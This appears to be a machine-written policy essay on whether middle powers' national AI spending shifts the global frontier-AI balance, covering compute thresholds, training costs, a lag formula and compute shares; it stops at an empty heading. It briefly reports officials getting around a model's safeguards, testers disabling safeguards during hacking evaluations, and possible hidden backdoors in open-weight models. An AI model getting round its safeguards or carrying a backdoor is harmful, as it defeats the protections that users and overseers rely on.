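# Whether national AI investment by middle powers changes the global balance in frontier AI development

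## What counts as a middle power, the frontier and a change in the balance

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and the two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. These figures come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects maintained by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, dozens of other governments have drawn up plans for their own chips, data centres and models, and many have put public money behind them. Writers on the subject usually call these states middle powers, and ask whether their spending changes the global balance in frontier AI. The answer depends on how "middle power", "frontier" and "change in the balance" are defined, and none of these terms has a settled meaning.

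### From chips to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. To make one, a developer needs many thousands of specialised processors, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and a site with enough electricity and cooling to run them together. It also needs an enormous amount of text and other data, and researchers skilled enough to manage a training run that lasts weeks or months. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run models. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute.

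Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. After each error, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for attempts that succeed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest, helpful assistants. Running the finished model also takes chips, for as long as people use it. In May 2026, *AI scaling*, a digest from the research group Epoch AI, reported that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

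A.X K1, a language model from a consortium that SK Telecom leads under a South Korean government programme, gives a sense of the quantities. According to CNAS, the consortium started with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips, expanded to 1,536, and spent about 73 days on pretraining. Its data came to roughly 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are active for any one token. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so one pass through the data takes about

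6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Regulators and analysts use training compute to rank models. A developer can calculate it before starting a run, whereas research talent and data quality have no good unit of measurement. It also tracks results reasonably well, and Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) made the case for using it in regulation, arguing that models had gained abilities, and with them risks, through ever larger training runs. Even so, they advised regulators to update any threshold as the technology changed and to use other measures alongside it.

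### The 10²⁶ line

The best-known threshold is in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law for AI developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. On the estimate above, A.X K1's pretraining run used about a fiftieth of the threshold.

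Other compute thresholds change which countries appear to be in the race. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The dataset behind Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) starts at 10²³, which corresponds to a training cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A.X K1 used about twenty times the dataset's minimum and a fifth of the European threshold. South Korea can therefore appear in a chart of "large-scale AI systems by country" but be absent from an equally accurate chart that starts at 10²⁶.

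A threshold of 10²⁶ operations clearly separates developers that can assemble and pay for a very large training run from those that adapt someone else's model on a few hundred chips. But it has several weaknesses as a definition of the frontier.

One problem with a fixed threshold is that it becomes outdated. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, too many to count as the frontier in any ordinary sense. California's legislators anticipated this problem and required a state department to review their law's definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

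The test also misses efficient developers. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. Its largest models may still exceed 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. Anthropic has favoured a lower line of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. Developers mostly keep their training totals secret, so outsiders applying the test have to rely on estimates, and Anthropic says the estimates for its own models were too high.

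The alternative is to measure ability directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework that puts models and tests on a single scale, even when two models were never given the same test. It assumes nothing about how ability grows with compute, which removes the bias against efficient developers. But test scores can overstate a developer's ability because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can get a good score this way without being able to produce the stronger model itself. Judging whether a country can build at the frontier therefore requires both test scores and some knowledge of how the model was developed.

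### Who is a middle power

The term "middle power" is old and contested in international relations. Scholars have classified states by material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international institutions and how their own diplomats describe them. Writers on AI have mostly dropped these criteria and defined the group by its distance from the frontier. Beyond that, their definitions begin to differ, except on chips.

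*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) uses "middle powers" to mean countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how it develops. *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) uses the term more strictly, for countries that have significant institutional and industrial capacity but cannot develop frontier AI. Liu (2026), writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge, uses it more loosely, for major, small and "non-great" powers alike.

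*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition. A jurisdiction qualifies if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. It must also have some weight as a market, a regional influence or a regulator. The sample includes the European Union and countries ranging from France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, though their estimated compute is below the threshold. The sample leaves out Saudi Arabia, which Chatham House includes.

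To study investment, we can take from these definitions the idea of a state or bloc that has substantial industrial and institutional capacity but no frontier developer. Wealth matters more here than in a study of regulation, since Peru can write an AI law far more easily than it can finance a frontier training run.

The United Kingdom is among the twenty, but Epoch AI's model table lists Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini 3 Pro, as a British organisation. DeepMind is based in London and has an American owner. Classifying developers strictly by headquarters would make Britain a frontier power, which seems wrong if the point is to identify who can direct a developer's work. Ownership and legal control are better guides to that than the location of the headquarters.

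The other problem is circularity. If a middle power is a state with no frontier developer, then no middle power can ever reach the frontier, because a state that got there would leave the category. The question is meaningful only if the list of middle powers is fixed at some date, so that one can check whether any of them later gains a frontier developer.

### Why governments want sovereign AI

This spending is usually called "sovereign AI". Chatham House uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, a definition so broad that it could describe almost any technology policy. CNAS defines a narrower term, "sovereign AI project", as a government-backed effort that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and puts material public investment into domestic compute, models or data.

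Middle powers invest in AI for overlapping reasons. One is security, which includes exposure to foreign law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House recounts that a Canadian government white paper warned about such foreign claims in November 2025. Governments also hope for economic growth, in Japan's case partly by using AI to make up for a shrinking workforce. Another motive is to serve local languages and culture, as Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models do. South Korea's lead strategist wants autonomy through "full-stack" control, with no critical part depending on a foreign company or government.

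According to Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. A Thai-language model that trails the best American system by two years may therefore be exactly what its sponsors paid for. It would be unfair to call that model a failure, but it is not evidence of a third force at the frontier.

### Three things that could change

"Changing the balance" can mean that someone new builds the most capable models, that a country gains irrevocable access to such models, or that a country shapes the rules their developers follow. A government can achieve any one of these without the others, but people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

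The measure of capability here is frontier lag, the time between a capability first appearing in the best model and its appearing in the model being assessed. The balance changes if a developer under a middle power's control trains a model that independent testers rank level with the best, or keeps its lag to a few months over several generations. One good launch is weak evidence, because the leaders release something better soon afterwards. A lag that holds steady or grows while public spending rises would count against a change. So would a series of models that score well only in the national language or are adapted from foreign ones.

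A middle power's investment can also shift the balance between the two leaders without adding a third. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has agreed to host a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first deployment outside the United States of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Chips there may add to an American company's capacity, which would affect the balance but would not show that the Emirates can build a frontier model.

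**Secure access.** In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models marks a reversal*). The company said it could not reliably comply any other way (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*). By the next morning, even foreign customers with paid-up contracts had no access.

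Such an order works like an export control, a legal rule that requires government permission before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign person or country. The test of secure access is whether services keep running after a refusal. A country passes, at least partly, if its ministries and firms can keep working for months with a model that runs on domestic hardware and that no foreign company can switch off. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, make this much easier. A binding supply agreement would also count, but only after it had survived an actual attempt to break it. A country fails if its services stop when the connection to the foreign supplier stops, even if it has many data centres on its territory.

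How much a pass is worth depends on what the Carnegie Endowment calls the frontier premium, the advantage of the best systems over open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a slightly older open-weight model is a reasonable fallback. If it is large, as it may be in cyber defence, the country has secured access to a model that doesn't meet its needs. CNAS points out that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies typically still depends on American chips, so the dependence shifts from cloud services to hardware. Chips are a chokepoint, a position in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever holds it can block everyone else. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the two leaders, so security of access is always a matter of degree and depends on the supplier and the length of time considered.

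Norm-setting means shaping the laws, standards, tests and expectations that AI developers follow. The clearest sign would be a frontier developer changing how it trains or tests a model worldwide because of a rule from Brussels, Seoul or Brasília. A weaker sign is other governments copying the rule. Passing a law or hosting a summit is not enough to show that a country has set a norm.

Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of a dispute about how often the strong version can happen. European data-protection law spread abroad because companies had to rebuild their systems to comply, and keeping a second, laxer set made no economic sense. One side argues that AI rules won't spread this way, since a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and write the extra paperwork only for Europe. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model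 itself, and that making a separate model for each market costs too much. A modified model sold worldwide would therefore count as evidence of a change in norms, while separate paperwork for one market would count against it.

Even a clear success might not be the result of investment. The EU's influence over foreign developers comes largely from the size of its market, which doesn't depend on public supercomputers. Crediting investment would require evidence that the spending bought something that mattered in the rule-making, such as engineers able to test a frontier model.

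### Why an announcement proves none of this

Public money is an input, and several steps separate it from any of the three outcomes. After announcing a sum, a government may sign contracts, receive chips, connect them to power and allocate them to users, who may or may not train a good model with them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) grades projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and its methodology warns that announced projects may never materialise. The index's investment totals nonetheless combine signalled intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, because the underlying documents do not consistently distinguish them.

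Even a completed project may add little to frontier development. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is operational, with a listed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips, but it runs on Oracle's platform, mainly to serve government and regulated industries. A.X K1 has no disclosed budget and used fewer than half as many chips, yet it produced a large model trained from scratch. Ranking the two by announced spending would put the one with less bearing on capability first. National chip counts can also mislead, because most AI chips are used for something other than frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that all the leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute.

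The balance also depends on how fast the leaders are growing. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace holds and a government takes 21 months to open a site that matches today's record, the site will have an eighth of the capacity of the largest one by then.

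## What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

The economic case against a middle power trying to compete at the frontier starts with the cost of developing a leading model, which rises several-fold a year. Most of that cost is experiments and salaries, so the cost of the final training run understates it. The leading companies keep their experimental results to themselves. A government that makes one large investment can therefore at best get near the frontier, and will fall behind again within a year or two. The evidence on cost is good, but much of the conclusion depends on know-how staying inside the leading companies, and the evidence for that is patchier.

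### How fast the price rises

Older estimates cover the cost of single training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, all from Epoch AI's database. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts growth in training costs at 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020, and projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It draws on a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which is old for this field.

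Newer figures come from the companies' finances and cover all of a developer's computing. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026.

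Part of this money pays for answering customers' queries, so the totals overstate what it costs to develop a model. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

Developers can rent chips, but a government that wants its own site must also pay to build it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. For comparison, Anthropic told American regulators in November 2026 that it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*).

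The leaders can plan on this scale because their revenue has kept pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It describes a feedback loop in which a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more compute for the next model. Investors still cover much of the cost. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. A state-funded developer with few customers has no such loop, so its growth depends on annual government funding.

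Costs may not keep rising at this rate. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of chips sold grows only about 2.5-fold a year. For the frontier to keep growing faster than that, either the leaders must take a rising share of the world's chips or the whole build-out must accelerate. Epoch AI thinks the acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

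### Where the money goes

The final training run produces the model that a company releases. Before that run, the company does smaller experiments to find out which ideas work, generates synthetic training data, and trains whole models that nobody outside ever sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share of research compute spending at three companies. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had recently published their accounts.

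That comes to about $32 million for final training runs at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai, each over roughly a year. Salaries cost more. Epoch AI's breakdown of the same accounts shows staff costs of $48 million at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $72 million at Z.ai in the first half. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap at Z.ai is large. The available figures for Anthropic don't separate salaries from other costs.

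These accounts also show what it costs to follow the frontier from some distance. MiniMax's total expenses were $314 million in nine months, and Z.ai's were $312 million in six. At those rates, such a company cost between $400 million and $630 million a year in 2025, which several middle-power governments could afford. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses similar evidence to argue that training is becoming a commodity. It notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions, at costs many states could afford.

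A follower could match the leaders for a fraction of the cost if most of the leaders' money goes on finding out what works and the follower can learn the answer without repeating the experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should then spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, though that figure is a lower bound. Estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, can't settle the question, but neither follower seems to have avoided the cost of experiments.

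### Does the 10²⁶ disclosure lower the barrier?

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations counts reinforcement learning too, as backslashN noted. Denain and Wu's method gives a rough idea of what a run of that size costs:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly price per chip.

An H100-class chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and developers achieve 15 to 35 percent of that peak in pretraining. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations would cost between about $120 million and $560 million. A run heavy in reinforcement learning would cost more, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Even so, this estimate is well below what the industry once expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted that a frontier model would cost about $1 billion to train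 in 2024, and the trend at the time pointed to $10 billion for the next generation.

So a middle power could pay for the final training run of a model that advances the frontier, but it would not know what to run. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家. If he is right, even other leading companies lack some of the knowledge needed to train models efficiently.

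Anthropic also keeps details of its AI development secret. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could speed up other developers.

Some know-how still reaches other developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference, and describes several cases of imitation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals followed within months. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations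 to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

Imitation has limits, though. A follower that learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train with it, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models. Researchers also move to the larger companies, which pay more. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

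Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders, since a leader gains little from a weaker model's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

Anthropic's disclosure therefore shifts the barrier more than it lowers it. Companies acquire know-how largely by running experiments, which require chips, so part of the barrier is still compute. A government could avoid some of these experiments by hiring people who already know the methods, but it would be bidding against companies with tens of billions in revenue.

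### How far behind a given budget puts a developer

Two opposing trends determine a follower's lag. The leaders spend more each year, while reaching any fixed capability costs less. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, which is faster than earlier work had found but broadly consistent with it.

Suppose a frontier model costs F today, the cost of the frontier grows by a factor g each year, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor a each year. A model that was at the frontier L years ago cost F/gᴸ at the time. Matching it has since become cheaper by a factor of aᴸ, so it now costs F/(g·a)ᴸ. A developer with budget B can afford the model for which this equals B, which gives

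L = ln(F/B) ÷ ln(g·a).

For example, if F = $1 billion, B = $100 million, g = 3.5 and a = 2.8, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 9.8, or about one year. If the budget never grows, the lag increases by ln g ÷ ln(g·a), or about 0.55 years, each year. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the budget at $100 million except where stated.

| Assumption | Lag today (years) | Lag added each year |
|---|---|---|
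| Base case | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Faster efficiency gains (a = 6) | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Slower efficiency gains (a = 1.9) | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Slower growth in frontier cost (g = 2) | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Frontier cost of $10 billion | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Budget doubles every year | 1.0 | 0.25 |

With Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure for efficiency gains, the estimated lag falls to about nine months, but a developer with a fixed budget still falls another five months behind each year. Faster efficiency gains can't prevent this, because the lag stays constant only if the budget grows as fast as the frontier's cost. In the base case, staying one year behind costs $350 million next year, $1.2 billion the year after and $4.3 billion the year after that. Getting closer also costs disproportionately more. A six-month lag costs about $320 million today, and a three-month lag $565 million.

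In the row with g = 2, the leaders' spending grows more slowly, yet the same budget leaves the follower further behind today. This is because the frontier of a year ago cost not much less than today's, so a tenfold gap in spending corresponds to more years. The slowdown helps the follower later, as the gap widens less quickly.

The choice of F affects the lag more than the efficiency rate does. A final run plausibly costs $1 billion, but the programme behind it may cost ten times as much, and raising F to $10 billion adds a year to the lag. On these assumptions, access to the leaders' experimental results would shorten a follower's lag by about a year.

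The formula also assumes that the follower gets every efficiency gain as soon as it appears. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much outsiders could gain from published methods by training small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is the value in the table's third row.

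Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, and gains at that size may be a poor guide to gains at the frontier. Many algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10 percent of the compute in a small run and 75 percent in a very large one. The public methods may therefore help more than Patel and Han measured, but a developer restricted to small runs would benefit less from them than the leaders do.

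Distillation helps the follower. If it triples what $100 million buys, the one-year lag falls to about six months. But that depends on the leaders selling access to their best models, and they don't sell all of them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's own charts include unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the latest scores well above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. A follower is therefore further behind the leaders' best models than a comparison with public models suggests.

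g and a are not constant either. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this as the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own development. If so, developers with less capable AI will also progress more slowly, because the leader has better AI to help with its research.

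nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models had a similar one-time doubling of pace in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, and Anthropic may simply have had the same jump a year later. A jump of that kind can reach followers too.

Finally, the formula assumes that money buys chips and trained staff immediately. A government may have to wait for a site, a power connection or an export licence, and while it waits, it falls behind as fast as if it had spent nothing.

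### Whether near-frontier is good enough

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht thinks that lagging behind the frontier could do a lot of harm to a middle power that cannot catch up. High-frequency traders pay for infrastructure that saves microseconds, and he expects AI to make similarly small advantages matter in many other industries. He also worries that attackers will have stolen or near-frontier models, and that ministries will have to deal with a flood of machine-written filings and legal challenges. He concludes that middle powers should import the best systems under agreements their governments negotiate.

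The gap depends heavily on the task. It can be hard to notice in ordinary conversation. Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94 percent on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97, but it trailed R1 by nine points on a harder science test.

The gap between open-weight and closed models was very large in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged twenty. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers switched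 off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Even so, a ministry responsible for cyber defence could not treat Kimi K3 as a near substitute.

Customers drop older models quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that demand for an unchanged model falls by 90 to 94 percent a year (2.3 to 2.8 log points) as the frontier advances. This supports Leicht less than it appears to, because customers who can switch easily will take the better product even if the old one still does the job. The fall in demand is a serious problem for any government that expects sales to pay for its developer's next model.

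*Against Comparative Advantage* defends sovereign models but agrees with Leicht that access to American systems should come first. Its author, a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, doubts that this access is secure, because the United States can restrict it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and might contain hidden backdoors. The paper therefore argues that state-backed laboratories should try to improve on the best open models and keep one available as a fallback. A better fallback would also give a government more leverage when it negotiates for access to American systems.

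The essay cites as its precedent POSCO, the South Korean steelmaker that the World Bank advised against in 1969 and called the world's most efficient producer in 1981. The comparison makes AI investment look more promising than it is, because a steel mill keeps working for decades and POSCO did not have to multiply its spending by 3.5 every year to keep its position.

Much of the case for a fallback depends on whether a government would trust a foreign open-weight model running on its own hardware. If it would, a domestic model has to beat one that anyone can download free, and a few hundred million dollars a year may not be enough for that. If it would not, even a clearly weaker domestic model is useful, because the government would otherwise have no model to use if foreign access were cut off. Leicht accepts a version of this argument, suggesting that European allies might share a developer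 such as Mistral as insurance, as long as they don't mistake it for a route to the frontier. He fears that a government with a few hundred million invested will keep waiting for results and push its own firms to use an inferior product in the meantime.

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) that most countries will gain far more from deploying AI across the economy than from joining the race to train it. It recommends that governments secure access to frontier systems, keep some domestic compute for health care and national security, and build smaller models where local needs justify them. This fits the uneven test results better than a general claim that near-frontier models do or don't suffice, since last year's model is probably good enough for a tax office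 but not for a cyber-defence agency.

Even a government that wants only a fallback has to plan for a recurring cost. In the base case above, a developer that starts one year behind and receives a flat $100 million a year will be more than two and a half years behind after three years.

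## Who holds the world's AI computing power

Much of that recurring cost would go on chips, and buyers in the United States already take most of the world's supply. Of the AI compute added since 2022, about 72 percent went to the United States, about 10 percent to China and roughly 18 percent to everyone else. Analysts estimate such shares from public reports of large clusters, customs records or chipmakers' accounts. All three methods show the same American lead, but estimates based on cluster reports and customs records differ by almost a factor of two on how much compute is outside the United States and China, including in the middle powers.

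### Clusters, shipments and owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the oldest of these estimates, used public reports to add up the performance of each country's clusters, which are groups of AI chips that work together. Epoch AI maintains the dataset. By its May 2025 figures, the United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

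The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in March 2025. Coverage varied by company, sector and type of hardware, but the paper treats the split between countries as broadly representative. That assumption is reasonable for the American share but riskier for a country with only a handful of clusters, where one unreported site could double the total. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

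These numbers have since been widely repeated. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, gives the United States 75 percent, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and all other countries 5 percent. The chart credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't independently confirm the cluster data, but it does show the European Union separately from other countries.

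Epoch AI's newer method tracks chips across borders. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so trade records can capture most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the results published in October 2026, which combine customs records with data on domestic production. The 72 percent for the United States and the 10 percent for China come from these results, and the Chinese figure includes the chips China makes itself.

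The American share may still be growing. 何 reports that the United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, but the article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so this figure is less reliable than the 72 percent. The article also reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. For the same reason, the number of chips a government says it is buying may be a poor measure of the computing power it will gain.

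Converting chips into H100-equivalents solves most of this problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, though. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

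About 18 percent of AI compute is outside the United States and China according to customs records, compared with about 10 percent according to the cluster data. Part of the difference may be that trade records include smaller installations, such as a ministry's few hundred chips or an ordinary cloud data centre, which may not appear in a list of notable clusters.

Smuggling could also account for some of it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The world total was a little over 15 million at about that time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If the customs estimate missed all the smuggled chips, adding the median estimate would shift about 4 percentage points of the world total from the rest of the world to China. Everyone else would then have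 about 14 percent, still more than the cluster data imply.

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI starts with chipmakers' revenue, then uses company accounts, capital spending and outside research to estimate how the chips are divided among buyers.

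That 71 percent covers chips that five American companies own in any country, and excludes other American owners such as SpaceX. The 72 percent from customs records instead covers chips located in the United States, whoever owns them. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts towards both the 71 percent and Sweden's part of the 18 percent. So some of the compute outside the United States and China, possibly a lot of it, belongs to American companies.

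### Territory, company and chip

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, researchers at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that compute sovereignty has three levels: whose territory the chips are on, whose companies own them, and whose companies designed them. They took a census of large cloud providers' regions, which are groups of data centres that customers can choose to use. For each region, they recorded the country, the provider's nationality and the AI chips available. They found AI chips in just over thirty countries. The census shows where a business can rent AI compute, but it counts regions instead of chips and leaves out private clusters, so it can't measure each country's share of the world's AI compute.

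The United Arab Emirates could become a major power in AI computing if capacity is counted by territory. Epoch AI lists a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that might hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. Counting by company gives a mixed picture, because the Emirati firm G42 will build the campus but run it with several American companies, and OpenAI is the listed user of a one-gigawatt part.

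Epoch AI's table lists no chip supplier for the full campus, but there are few options. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the remainder. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Emirates would control the land, the electricity supply and part of the business, but the campus will almost certainly depend on American chips, which the United States can refuse to export.

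The British cloud company Fluidstack plans a one-gigawatt campus in France. The campus does better at the second level because its listed user is Mistral, a French developer, but no better at the third, because Epoch AI expects it to run on about 500,000 Nvidia chips. Location and ownership can also differ for sites in the United States. Nebius, a cloud company with headquarters in Amsterdam, plans a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey, which will count towards the American share by territory and the Dutch share by ownership.

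The importance of each of the three levels depends on what a government wants. Territory gives it legal power over the building and some assurance that its data stay in the country, but local servers wouldn't have helped when Anthropic disabled its two newest models worldwide. Domestic ownership lets a country keep running an open-weight model after a dispute with a foreign supplier. Foreign chips already installed would probably keep working too, but the owner might not be able to replace or add to them. Because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast, the country would then have only a small share of it within two years.

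### Which figure matters for frontier training

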